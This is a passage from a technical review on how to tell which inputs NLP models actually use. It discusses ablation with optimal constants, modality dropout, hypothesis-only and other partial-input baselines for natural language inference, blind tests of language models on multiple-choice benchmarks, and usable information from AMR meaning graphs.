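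Cross-setting evaluation is meant to show which information a model uses, which is already a reason against conditional sampling. Conditional sampling also has a more basic problem with meaning graphs. A parser that always gives the same output for the same sentence allows only one graph per sentence, so sampling a graph to fit the sentence would restore the one researchers had just removed. The score wouldn't change, even if the model based every answer on the graph. Sampling a sentence to fit a graph could change the input, since sentences in different tenses can share a graph, but the new sentence would still express nearly everything in the old one.

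### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson take the opposite approach and look for the constant that does the least damage. Let M(x) be a model's normal output for input x, and M(x, a) its output when a constant a replaces one component. L measures how far apart two outputs are. The optimal constant is

```
a*  =  the value of a that minimises the average of  L( M(x, a), M(x) )  over x
```

The constant a* is found by starting from the component's average value and adjusting it step by step to reduce the loss. No replacement chosen independently of x can have a lower average loss, because a random replacement's average loss is the average over the constants it might produce, which can't be lower than the loss of the best one. If another replacement does more damage than a*, the extra damage can't come from lost information, because a* contains no information about x either.

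The excess can be very large. Li and Janson tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". They replaced the model's internal components one at a time. For the median component, the constant chosen to minimize the damage did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as the average value and 17.7% as much as a value taken from another random sentence. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the zeros themselves rather than from the lost information.

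The percentages are for parts inside a network, not whole inputs, so they don't carry over to a missing graph. But the method could be adapted by replacing the graph's representation with a fixed set of numbers. This would act like the placeholder graph in the invented example, which restored Model A's score but not Model B's. In a real network, a small loss with the best fixed set would be strong evidence that the model barely needs the graph. A large loss would be less conclusive, because for some models every possible set may be misleading.

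### Training with inputs randomly dropped

If a model does poorly on inputs with missing words because it never saw any in training, researchers can add some to the training data. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words. The resulting models lost an average of 0.7 points of ordinary accuracy across six datasets. When words were missing, they scored up to 22.9 points higher than models with standard training, and the choice of what to replace the missing words with no longer made much difference.

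Withholding a whole input, such as sound or pictures, during training is usually called modality dropout. *Training Strategies for Modality Dropout Resilient Multi-Modal Target Speaker Extraction* (2025) describes a simple version for a system that picks out one person's voice using a voice sample and a video of the speaker. The system trains with both clues in a third of cases, only the video in another third, and only the voice sample in the rest, with zeros replacing the missing clue.

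Dropping inputs more often during training can make a model more robust to missing inputs, but it can also lower the model's score when all inputs are present. *AffectVerse* (2026) reports that, without dropping, the score of a model that recognises emotions from several kinds of input fell by 5.12% when inputs were missing. Dropping inputs 15% of the time cut that loss by 63%, but lowered the score by 0.57% when all inputs were present. Dropping them 30% of the time cut the loss to 0.66%, but lowered the score with all inputs by 1.95%. *AffectVerse* interprets the original 5.12% loss as a sign that the model relied too much on connections between its inputs, though the cause could equally be that the model had never trained with missing inputs.

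Gains from dropping inputs during training are not always so clear. *PULSE* (2026) compares training with and without dropping on recordings of people's movements, muscle activity and gaze during everyday tasks, testing each on eight combinations of inputs. Dropping improved the F1 score by 0.056 when motion capture was missing and by 0.074 when the body-worn motion sensors were missing. With only five splits of the data, the larger gain could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.093). The smaller gain (p = 0.040) is one of eight comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely.

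Dropping inputs during training works reasonably well for making models robust, but as a way to find out what a model relies on, it has the same weakness as ROAR, because it produces a different model. *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026) recommends it because it changes the model. A system for diagnosing lorry engines had learned to use its strongest input and treat the other two as noise, and dropping each input 20% of the time forced it to use all three.

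Suppose Models A and B from the invented example, which both scored 50% without the graph, now train further with one input missing in some examples. Model A learns to ignore the empty field, while Model B learns to read sentences. Both then score 90% in every column, so the grid no longer shows how they differed. A high score after this kind of training doesn't show that the original drop in accuracy came only from the unfamiliar input.

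Hase and colleagues' results have the same ambiguity. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, they searched for the words whose removal most reduced a model's confidence. With one search method, removing those words lowered confidence by 55.8 points in standard models and 31.6 points in models trained on text with gaps. They attribute such differences to standard models being unfamiliar with inputs that have gaps. But models trained with gaps may also have learned to rely on more words, so that losing a few matters less. Training with gaps avoids this ambiguity only when the model trained that way is also the one people intend to use.

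*Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series* (2026) estimates how much a model relies on each input from the rate at which that input is dropped by the end of training. The program drops an input more often if the weights that process it are receiving larger corrections. In one test, removing accelerometers, which had a high dropping rate, lowered the score more than removing a temperature sensor, which had a low one. This comparison is more convincing than an ordinary removal test because the model had more practice working without the accelerometers. If only unfamiliarity mattered, removing the temperature sensor should have done more harm.

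### Checks that separate the two causes

The easiest way to check for unfamiliar input is to compare a model's score with a floor. Hameed and colleagues set the floor by training a model on shuffled labels, so that it can't learn the task. They suspect unfamiliar input whenever a working model scores below the floor, because missing information alone should not make a model worse than one that never had any. However, a score at or above the floor doesn't rule out unfamiliar input. Model A's score fell entirely because the input was unfamiliar, yet at 50% it was no worse than guessing. No score in the entailment grid is clearly below such a floor either.

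A more useful control is an uninformative filler, like the placeholder graph in the invented example. For the text model whose score fell to 0.47, researchers could add the same graph string, about as long as a real one, to every pair. If the score still fell to around 0.47, the notation or the length would be enough to explain the loss. If it stayed near 0.84, the loss would come from what the real graphs contain, such as the extra copies of words like "judge" and "pay".

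*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) tested fillers on entailment models by adding phrases with no content to MNLI sentence pairs. Adding "and true is true" five times after the premise lowered the score of ESIM, the older model mentioned earlier, by 2.5%, so the extra length did little harm. Another version adds the equally empty phrase "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. Models tend to associate "not" with contradiction, and their scores dropped on this version.

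A filler can therefore have no logical content and still push a model towards one label. This is hard to avoid with pairs of graphs. If the premise and hypothesis get the same dummy graph, a model may predict entailment because the graphs match, and if they get different ones, it may predict non-entailment because they differ. Researchers should try several fillers, both matching and different. If one restores the score, that is good evidence that unfamiliar input caused the drop, but only if they did not choose that filler for its score on the same test examples.

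Liu and colleagues let the model adapt by training it further on a small number of examples in the new form, then test it on both the new form and the old one. They found three patterns with the altered MNLI pairs.

| Change to the pairs | Score on altered pairs after brief training | Score on original pairs |
|---|---|---|
| "And true is true" or "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 100 examples closed over 90% of ESIM's gap | Stayed high |
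| Spelling errors, or a much longer premise | Little improvement | Stayed the same |
| Questions of quantity | 100 examples closed ESIM's whole gap | Fell substantially |

They read quick recovery as a sign that the original training data had lacked variety, and failure to recover as a weakness of the model. The pattern in the last row is harder to interpret, because ESIM can't have learned arithmetic from 100 examples and the altered pairs had their own shortcuts. About 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled neutral. Adaptation can also teach a model to give the most common label if the new examples are unbalanced. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar result for RoBERTa on questions about tables, where training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved scores on altered tests but lowered them on the original ones.

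For the entailment grid, the check would involve training the combined model on perhaps 100 balanced pairs without graphs, then testing it on other pairs without graphs. A jump from 0.53 to nearly 0.84 would suggest that the model could already judge sentences and that the missing graphs had disrupted it. But even a model that had ignored the sentences might learn to use them quickly, because BERT learned a lot of English in pretraining. The graph model is a good control because its training on MNLI included no sentences. If it improved just as much from the same 100 pairs, the combined model's recovery would be little evidence of what it had learned before.

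Even a full recovery wouldn't show that the combined model doesn't use its graphs when it has them. It might have learned to use both inputs and to follow the graph whenever the two conflict, and checking this requires a swap test.

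## Models trained on part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model trained and tested on only part of the input. Like ROAR, it measures what the remaining input reveals about the answer but can't show how an existing model works. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure in four steps: choose the part to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a model from scratch, and test it on the shortened test examples. The training and test examples have the same form, so unfamiliar input can't explain the score.

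### Hypothesis-only models

A hypothesis such as "The boy is asleep" could get any of the three inference labels, depending on the premise, so a model that never receives the premise should do little better than guess. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018) and Poliak and colleagues (2018) found that such models do far better than guessing.

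Gururangan et al. and Poliak et al. both tested MNLI and the older SNLI, a set of about 570,000 pairs whose premises are photo captions. Gururangan et al. used fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, while Poliak et al. used a neural network that reads the words in order.

| Accuracy (%) | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 |
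| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0 | 53.9 |
| Neural network, hypothesis only | 69.0 | 55.5 |

The clues come mostly from how people write hypotheses on request. Given the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", a writer can most quickly produce a true hypothesis by making the caption vaguer and a false one by negating it.

| Label | Common way to write the hypothesis | Typical words in SNLI |
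|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Make the premise more general | "animal", "outdoors", "at least" |
| Neutral | Add a plausible detail or reason | "tall", "because", "competition" |
| Contradiction | Deny the premise, or put someone to sleep | "nobody", "sleeping", "cat" |

In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, all 52 containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping". "Cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length is a clue too, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral. Annotators may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed hypothesis for a caption about two dogs. Both "animals" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment.

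A classifier can still predict the label from the hypothesis alone when a language model wrote the hypothesis. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT model trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

A score above chance doesn't always come from a flaw in the data, though. One of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested covers properties of the things mentioned in a sentence. Without being given the premise, their model correctly accepted "Mr. Falls was sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". It could do so using general knowledge about people and campaigns, which is reasonable for a language model to have.

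### A shortcut in the data and a shortcut in the model

Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether models that receive both sentences use the same clues. They called a test pair easy if fastText labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard if it didn't. ESIM, trained on both sentences, scored 92.6% on easy SNLI pairs and 71.3% on hard ones. On MNLI, it scored 86.2% and 59.3%. They concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts".

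But the same scores show that ESIM often used the premise. Hard pairs are defined as those fastText got wrong, so the word clues in their hypotheses mostly point to the wrong label. ESIM still got 71.3% of the hard SNLI pairs right. Some hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons, such as a disputed label, which would lower any model's score.

The argument from the hypothesis-only score to the full model has a step that the baseline can't supply:

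1. A hypothesis-only model does well, so the hypotheses in this dataset contain clues to the label.
2. A model trained on both sentences learns those clues and follows them instead of comparing the sentences.
3. Its score therefore overstates how well it judges inference.

Step 2 is the unstated assumption, and it is about a different model from the one in step 1. It is plausible, because a word like "nobody" is easier to learn than a comparison of two sentences. But clues that give only about 70% accuracy on SNLI leave about 30% of the pairs unsolved, so training still rewards a model for using the premise. Training gives a model less reason to look beyond the lexical overlap shortcut, because so few MNLI training pairs contradict it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare a model trained on full inputs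 to a person learning from examples that contain hints. That person may learn to do the task properly, even though someone given only the hints would have to rely on them.

Their RoBERTa models reached 70% on SNLI when trained on the hypothesis alone and 91% when trained on both sentences, a retraining gain of 21 points. A model could get that gain by using the premise only when the hypothesis gives no clear clue. To find out whether it does, researchers need pairs where the hypothesis suggests one label and the premise supports another.

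### Editing the premise by hand

Srikanth and Rudinger chose SNLI test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, then rewrote each premise so that the right label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally followed a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label changes from contradiction to entailment.

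They wrote 50 examples for each of the six possible changes of label, and a second person labelled the examples independently as a check. The table gives the accuracy of the RoBERTa model trained on both sentences.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 0.42 | | 0.78 |
| Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.78 | |

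A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer before and after each edit, so it would fail on every edited pair whose original it had answered correctly. RoBERTa averaged 73%, which is strong evidence that it uses the premise even when the hypothesis contains clues to another label. It scored a similar 75% and 76% on 300 edited examples from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

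However, the paper's title is stronger than these results support. Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. With 50 examples, that figure is uncertain by about 14 points either way, but it is still far below the others. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain added details, and these may have led the model to keep answering "neutral" even when the new premise confirmed them. The paper's discussion is more cautious than its title and describes partial-input baselines as warning signs that a model might be ignoring context.

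### Replacing the premise automatically

Editing by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea with what they call the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test. For inference, it works like this:

1. Keep the test pairs that the model labels entailment or contradiction.
2. Replace each premise with one from another random example. The two sentences are now almost certainly unrelated, so the right label is neutral.
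3. Count how often the model's answer changes. This percentage is its attentiveness. Elazar and colleagues averaged it over five replacements for each pair.

The test covered ten datasets for inference, paraphrase detection, reading comprehension and questions about pictures. The table gives results for six of them, with up to 12 fine-tuned models on each, drawn from the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and three kinds of T5. For reading comprehension, a model is counted as right after a swap if it says the passage doesn't contain the answer.

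| Dataset | Task | Most common label (%) | Best partial-input model (%) | Attentiveness of full models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Inference | 52.7 | 63.2 | 97.0–100 |
| WANLI | Inference | 48.3 | 55.7 | 97.8–99.8 |
| MNLI | Inference | 35.4 | 61.7 | 46.9–81.8 |
| PAWS | Paraphrase | 55.8 | 58.6 | 78.7–100 |
| QQP | Paraphrase | 63.2 | 78.8 | 97.1–99.9 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Reading | 33.4 | 98.5 | 97.6–99.5 |

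Elazar and colleagues conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a poor guide to what full models do. Their main example, SQuAD2.0, supports this less well than it appears to, because their "question-only" model still received a random passage with the correct answer inserted. The answer may be easy to spot in a passage where it doesn't belong, which would explain why this model scored 98.5% when the best model with the real passage scored 89.6%. QQP, a set of paired questions from the website Quora, is better evidence. A model given only one question predicts the label 15.6 points better than always choosing the most common label, yet the full models changed nearly all their answers when Elazar and colleagues replaced the other question.

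On MNLI, the models changed far fewer answers. When given an unrelated premise, a T5 model changed the fewest, 46.9%, but it had barely learned the task (its ordinary accuracy was only 60.9%). The other 11 models changed between 64% and 82% of their answers. In five of the six model families, the large version was more accurate than the base version but changed fewer answers.

If a model's answer stays the same after the premise is swapped for an unrelated one, the model may have relied on the hypothesis alone, or it may have used the new premise and labeled the unrelated pair a contradiction. MNLI's annotators wrote every hypothesis with its premise in view, so the training data contains few neutral pairs on unrelated subjects, and the swapped pairs are unlike most training examples. The second explanation can't easily account for an "entailment" answer that stays the same after the swap,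 so a breakdown by label would help distinguish the two.

Adding swapped pairs labelled neutral to the training data raised T5-large's attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7% and left its ordinary accuracy at 89.3%. The model could evidently learn to reject unrelated pairs, but as with other kinds of retraining, the result doesn't show how the original model made its predictions.

High attentiveness doesn't mean a model uses the premise well. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model relying on lexical overlap could score nearly perfectly on their test and still fail HANS, because random sentences share few words. The hand-edited premises are a harder test because the model has to predict the new label correctly.

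The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they used different data. Srikanth and Rudinger used SNLI. Elazar and colleagues had to leave it out because only 70% of the 50 swapped SNLI pairs they checked were neutral. Many SNLI captions describe a man or a woman who could be the same person in both sentences, so a swapped pair is often not neutral.

Other work has found evidence both for and against models using shortcuts based on part of the input. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, studied multiple-choice tests that language models can often answer from the choices alone. On 820 questions selected to expose this shortcut, none of 12 models relied on it when the question was also present. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) gave a RoBERTa inference model uninformative premises. Its accuracy was below chance on hard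 hypotheses and 23.3 points higher on easy ones. The model had clearly learned the clues in the hypotheses, although it may follow them less when the premise is informative.

### Why a score at chance does not clear a dataset

Just as a high partial-input score doesn't show that a full-input model uses shortcuts, a low one doesn't show that a dataset is free of them. Feng and colleagues demonstrate the second point with artificial versions of SNLI. In the first, they made three copies of each example, one for each label, and replaced the premise in each copy with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model sees the same sentence with three different labels, so it can't beat chance, while a model with both inputs can read the label from the premise.

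A premise-only baseline would reveal that trick, so the second version adds one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F). Neither the premise nor the hypothesis alone is then enough to identify the label.

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
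| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and column, so one code word alone gives no information about the label, but the two together determine it. If the dataset contains only these nine combinations, both partial-input baselines score at chance, while a full model can score 100% without understanding any of the sentences.

A hypothesis-only model cannot detect lexical overlap, a shortcut that depends on which words the two sentences share. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs and only 0.2% of the others.

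Feng and colleagues also looked for hidden patterns in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the pairs the first model got wrong. With both full sentences, BERT scored 88.3%. In one example, the model receives "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", and correctly answers "contradiction". Children near cameras in the captions are usually smiling.

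Feng and colleagues count the whole gain as an artefact because the extra word looks useless to a person. That seems too strict, because in another of their examples the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is about a boy playing with toys, so the word is some evidence that the hypothesis is true. Whether or not the gain is an artefact, the premise contained a simple clue that the hypothesis-only baseline had missed.

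Researchers still make the inference that Feng and colleagues warned against. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that models did significantly worse with only the hypothesis than with both sentences, and concludes that the dataset has no hypothesis-only artefacts. SNLI would pass the same test despite its known artefacts, since RoBERTa loses 21 points there without the premise. Testing for these artefacts requires comparing the hypothesis-only score with chance, and even a score at chance rules out only the patterns that the particular model could find in the hypothesis.

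### Blind tests of current language models

Researchers using current language models often skip the training and prompt an existing model with part of the input missing. This is quick, but it measures how well that model can answer from its earlier training or by guessing. It can miss patterns that a model would learn from examples.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting and training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer multiple-choice tests from the answer choices alone. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge where guessing scores 10%, the model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of an older test, made because models could answer the original without the question. It looked like an improvement when researchers prompted models with only the choices,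 but the trained model scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found the same for questions about pictures and videos. They split each test into five parts and scored each part with a text-only model trained on the questions and answers in the other four. The figures below are the average probability, in per cent, that the model gave to the right choice.

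| Multiple-choice questions from | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

Before training, VSI-Bench and MMStar seem equally hard to answer without the visual input. Training models without that input shows that VSI-Bench, whose questions come from templates, has many more patterns to learn than MMStar. On MMMU, such training adds almost nothing, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the questions without the picture, which Brown and colleagues attribute mostly to knowledge from pretraining.

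There is also evidence that a model trained on the full input can pick up the shortcut. Training a video model on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates raised its score by 20.4 points when it was tested with the video and by 18.8 points when it was tested without it. Most of what the model learned therefore works without the video, although it may still use the video when it has one.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays. Without receiving the X-rays, it beat both the average radiologist and the leading multimodal models they tested. This partial-input baseline shows that the questions and answer choices reveal a lot about the correct answers, but it doesn't show that the multimodal models got their scores the same way.

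Asadi and colleagues also removed the pictures from six common tests and found that four leading models of late 2025 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. That figure includes correct guesses. On a four-choice test, a model that scores 80% with the picture and guesses at random without it would keep 31% of its accuracy. The wording of the prompt also matters, since GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it there was no picture and asked it to guess.

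A low blind score from prompting needs the same care. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 522 questions about what people infer from a scene at a glance. Its score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without the pictures and videos. The questions require written answers rather than a choice between options, so the result is good evidence that this model can't guess most of the answers. Only training would test whether a model could learn to guess them from similar questions.

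A high blind score can also reflect real ability. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave 12 language models only the answer choices, and GPT-5 answered 55.7% of a set of school science questions correctly. In their written reasoning, the models often tried to work out the missing question. When they did, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time if their answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong. *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool for finding faulty test questions, reports a shortcut only if models find the answer from the choices and guess the question incorrectly.

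### Partial-input baselines in a train-by-test grid

In the grid for text and graphs, the partial-input baselines are A[T,T] and A[G,G], the matched scores of the models trained on one input. A[TG,T] and A[TG,G] also come from tests with one input, but they aren't partial-input baselines because those models were trained on both. Elazar and colleagues call testing a model this way the "naive solution", since it can't distinguish reliance on the missing input from a reaction to unfamiliar input. GPT-6 Astra's 6.6% is closer in kind to these scores than to a partial-input baseline.

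The two baselines show how much a model can do with one input, not which input the combined model uses. A high score for either baseline isn't a sign of a shortcut, as a high hypothesis-only score would be, because the text and the graphs each cover both the premise and the hypothesis. Min and colleagues' text model is meant to do the task from sentences.

To find shortcuts, each setting needs a baseline trained on only the hypothesis, either its text or its graph. Poliak and colleagues trained the text baseline on MNLI, and it scored 55.5%. Min and colleagues did not include the graph baseline. It would be worth running because AMR marks negation explicitly, so a model could probably still use the link between negation and contradiction. Even if this baseline scored at chance, a model trained on both graphs could still use a shortcut that compares them, such as the overlap of their node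 names.

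## Information present in a graph and information a model can use

Adding graphs to the sentences didn't raise BERT's accuracy in the entailment experiment. A parser computes each graph from the sentence alone, so the graph can't contain any information about the answer that the sentence lacks. Adding the graph could still help a model, though, because the model may be unable to use information that is present in the sentence.

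### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures information in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, no computation on X can increase it:

```
I(t(X); Y)  ≤  I(X; Y)      for any function t
```

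If X is a pair of sentences and t is a parser, then t(X) is the pair of graphs. The graphs contain at most as much information about the label as the sentences do, and often less, since AMR drops things like tense. This limit holds however good the parser is, even if it was trained on graphs made by people, because a trained parser is a fixed function of the sentence.

By the same reasoning, decrypting a message would be pointless. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives this example. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text from the encrypted version, so both have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. But a real reader learns almost nothing from the encrypted version.

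### Usable information

Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set of models, V, such as every model that fine-tuning BERT could produce. A model gives each label a probability, and its surprise at the correct label is −log2 of that probability. The usable information, or V-information, in an input is the amount by which it lowers the average surprise of the best model in V:

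```
H_V(Y)      =  lowest average surprise in V with an empty input
H_V(Y | X)  =  lowest average surprise in V with the input X

I_V(X → Y)  =  H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)
```

If V, the set of functions a model can use, contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, a graph can have more usable information than the sentence it was made from. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says it is not a violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use and creates no new information. They differ only in wording, since the inequality still holds for mutual information but doesn't hold for usable information.

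Suppose that two labels are equally common and the models in V can't parse. Models given text can only check whether the sentences share their words, which gives the right label for three pairs in four. Models given graphs can follow the role labels, which give the right label for nine pairs in ten and the wrong one for the rest because of parser mistakes.

| Input | Probability given to the correct label | Average surprise (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
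|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 for every pair | 1.000 | 0 |
| Text | 0.75 for three quarters of pairs, 0.25 for the rest | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| Graphs | 0.9 for nine tenths of pairs, 0.1 for the rest | 0.469 | 0.531 |

The graphs have almost three times as much usable information as the text. The sentences still contain at least 0.531 bits of mutual information, since the parser can turn them into the graphs. The graphs help because the parser has already done computation that the models in V can't do. The parser learned this computation from graphs made by people, so its output can give the model human knowledge of language, even though it adds no facts about the particular sentence.

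Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a version for single examples, pointwise V-information or PVI:

```
PVI(x → y)  =  log2 p(y given x)  −  log2 p(y given an empty input)
```

For a pair where shared words suggest the wrong label, the text has a PVI of log2 0.25 − log2 0.5 = −1 bit, so the model would have done better on that pair with no input. If the parser gets the same pair right, the graphs have a PVI of log2 0.9 − log2 0.5 = 0.85 bits. The usable information is the average PVI over all pairs.

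Estimating these quantities requires fine-tuning two models, one on the real inputs and one on empty strings. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for BERT on SNLI, where the maximum is about 1.58 bits because the three labels are equally common. They also trained models on altered inputs.

| Average PVI (bits) | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
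| Both sentences, words in random order | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Only the words found in both sentences | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Shuffling the words in SNLI reduces the information BERT can use by only 5% to 8%. Either few sentence pairs depend on who does what to whom, or many do and BERT can't work this out from word order. A meaning graph could help substantially only in the second case.

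To find out what a graph adds to text, researchers need a conditional version of the measure, from *Conditional probing* (2021):

```
I_V(graph → Y | text)  =  H_V(Y | text) − H_V(Y | text and graph)
```

Usable information is the retraining gain, expressed in bits instead of accuracy. In theory it can't be negative, because V, the set of models considered, has to include models that ignore the extra input. A measured gain can still be negative, like BERT's −0.01 from graphs on MNLI, if training doesn't find the best model or the scores vary by chance. The definition also assumes that training and test examples come from the same source, so we can estimate usable information only from the matched evaluations in a grid, not the mismatched ones.

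### When the graph was easier to use than the text

An older test shows that a model can get far more usable information from a graph than from a text with the same facts. For *CLUTRR*, Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) generated family trees and had crowdworkers turn facts from them into short stories. In one story, Frank's father is Brett, Frank's brother is Boyd, and Boyd has a son, Jim. The model must work out how Brett and Jim are related.

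A graph network given the facts as a graph correctly answered every question on stories that needed two or three facts. The best text model, which combined BERT with an older type of network, answered 67% correctly. Much of the difficulty came from the wording, because the text models became competitive with the graph network when Sinha and colleagues used the same phrasings in the training and test stories.

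The graph network had an advantage over a model given AMR because it received the true facts instead of a parser's version of them. Adding a redundant chain of true facts at test time still cut its score to 24%. A graph network trained with such chains scored 98%, so unfamiliar input caused nearly all of the loss.

### AMR in prompts

Language models have improved greatly since 2019, so a parser has less to contribute. Users also often prompt a trained model without training it further. *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters by comparing "388+12" with the same sum written out in words. Digits make the calculation simpler, but only for a system that has learned to use them. The best representation is the one that leaves the simplest computation to learn if researchers can train the model, and otherwise the one the model already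 handles well.

Prompting reduces V, the set of models considered when measuring usable information, to a single model. That model may not be able to ignore an unhelpful graph, so adding one can lower its score. Jin and colleagues found such losses when they compared GPT-4's performance on text with and without its AMR.

| Task | Score with text | Change after adding AMR |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection (PAWS) | 78.25 | −3.04 |
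| Translation (WMT16) | 27.52 | −0.83 |
| Identifying logical fallacies | 55.61 | −0.49 |
| Extracting events from biomedical papers (PubMed45) | 39.65 | −3.87 |
| Turning questions into database queries (SPIDER) | 43.78 | +0.61 |

These averages combine many changes in both directions. On PAWS, where the model judges whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, AMR corrected 16.5% of the answers and spoiled 20.2%. Jin and colleagues found it hard to predict which examples would benefit. Idioms were one source of errors. The graph for "Her swan song disappointed her fans" contains a song and a swan, so it is more similar to the graph for a sentence about her bird song than to the graph for one about her final performance.

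Some prompting results favour AMR, but the gains mostly disappear once the model is fine-tuned or given examples. When Raut and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B summarise conversations without worked examples, adding AMR raised the similarity between its summaries and human ones from 66% to 76%. After fine-tuning, the scores were 75% without AMR and 76% with it. On SNLI, with no examples in the prompt, AMR raised the F1 score of a smaller model, Phi-3, from 27% to 39%. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the text-only model was hardly doing the task. With five examples, Phi-3 reached 82% from text alone, and adding AMR no longer helped.

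### The claim that fine-tuning makes AMR useful

*SR-LLM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor prompting results to the notation. Adding linearised structures to Llama 3.1's prompts lowered its F1 score on PAWS from 41.59 to 36.41, while describing the same structures in plain English raised it to 44.77. These scores are averages over AMR, syntax trees and logical formulas. The benefit was smaller for stronger models, and GPT-4o-mini improved on only about half of the ten tasks.

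Their larger gains came from fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on all ten tasks together. They trained it on text alone, on text with structures, or on an equal mix of the two, and tested each model with and without structures. This grid shows the PAWS results for each combination of training and test input.

| PAWS, F1 score | Test on text | Test on text and structures |
|---|---|---|
| **Train on text** | 68.94 | 64.07 |
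| **Train on text and structures** | 65.34 | 75.39 |
| **Train on an equal mix** | 68.66 | 81.04 |

The reported gain of 12.38 points is the difference between the last row's two scores. It splits into a retraining gain of 12.10 points (81.04 − 68.94) and a mismatch loss of only 0.28 (68.94 − 68.66). Half of this model's training examples had no structures, so the gain can't be explained by text alone being an unfamiliar format. If the scores are sound, this is strong evidence that the structures contained usable information that Llama couldn't get from the text.

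But the retraining gain also depends on how well the researchers trained the text-only model. On SNLI, the text-only model scored 35.53, and the mixed model scored 54.92 with structures. The text-only score is only slightly better than guessing, while even BERT gets about 91% of SNLI pairs right. Any addition looks valuable when compared with a poorly trained text-only model, and the grid doesn't show how well that model was trained.

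### The attempt to reproduce the gain

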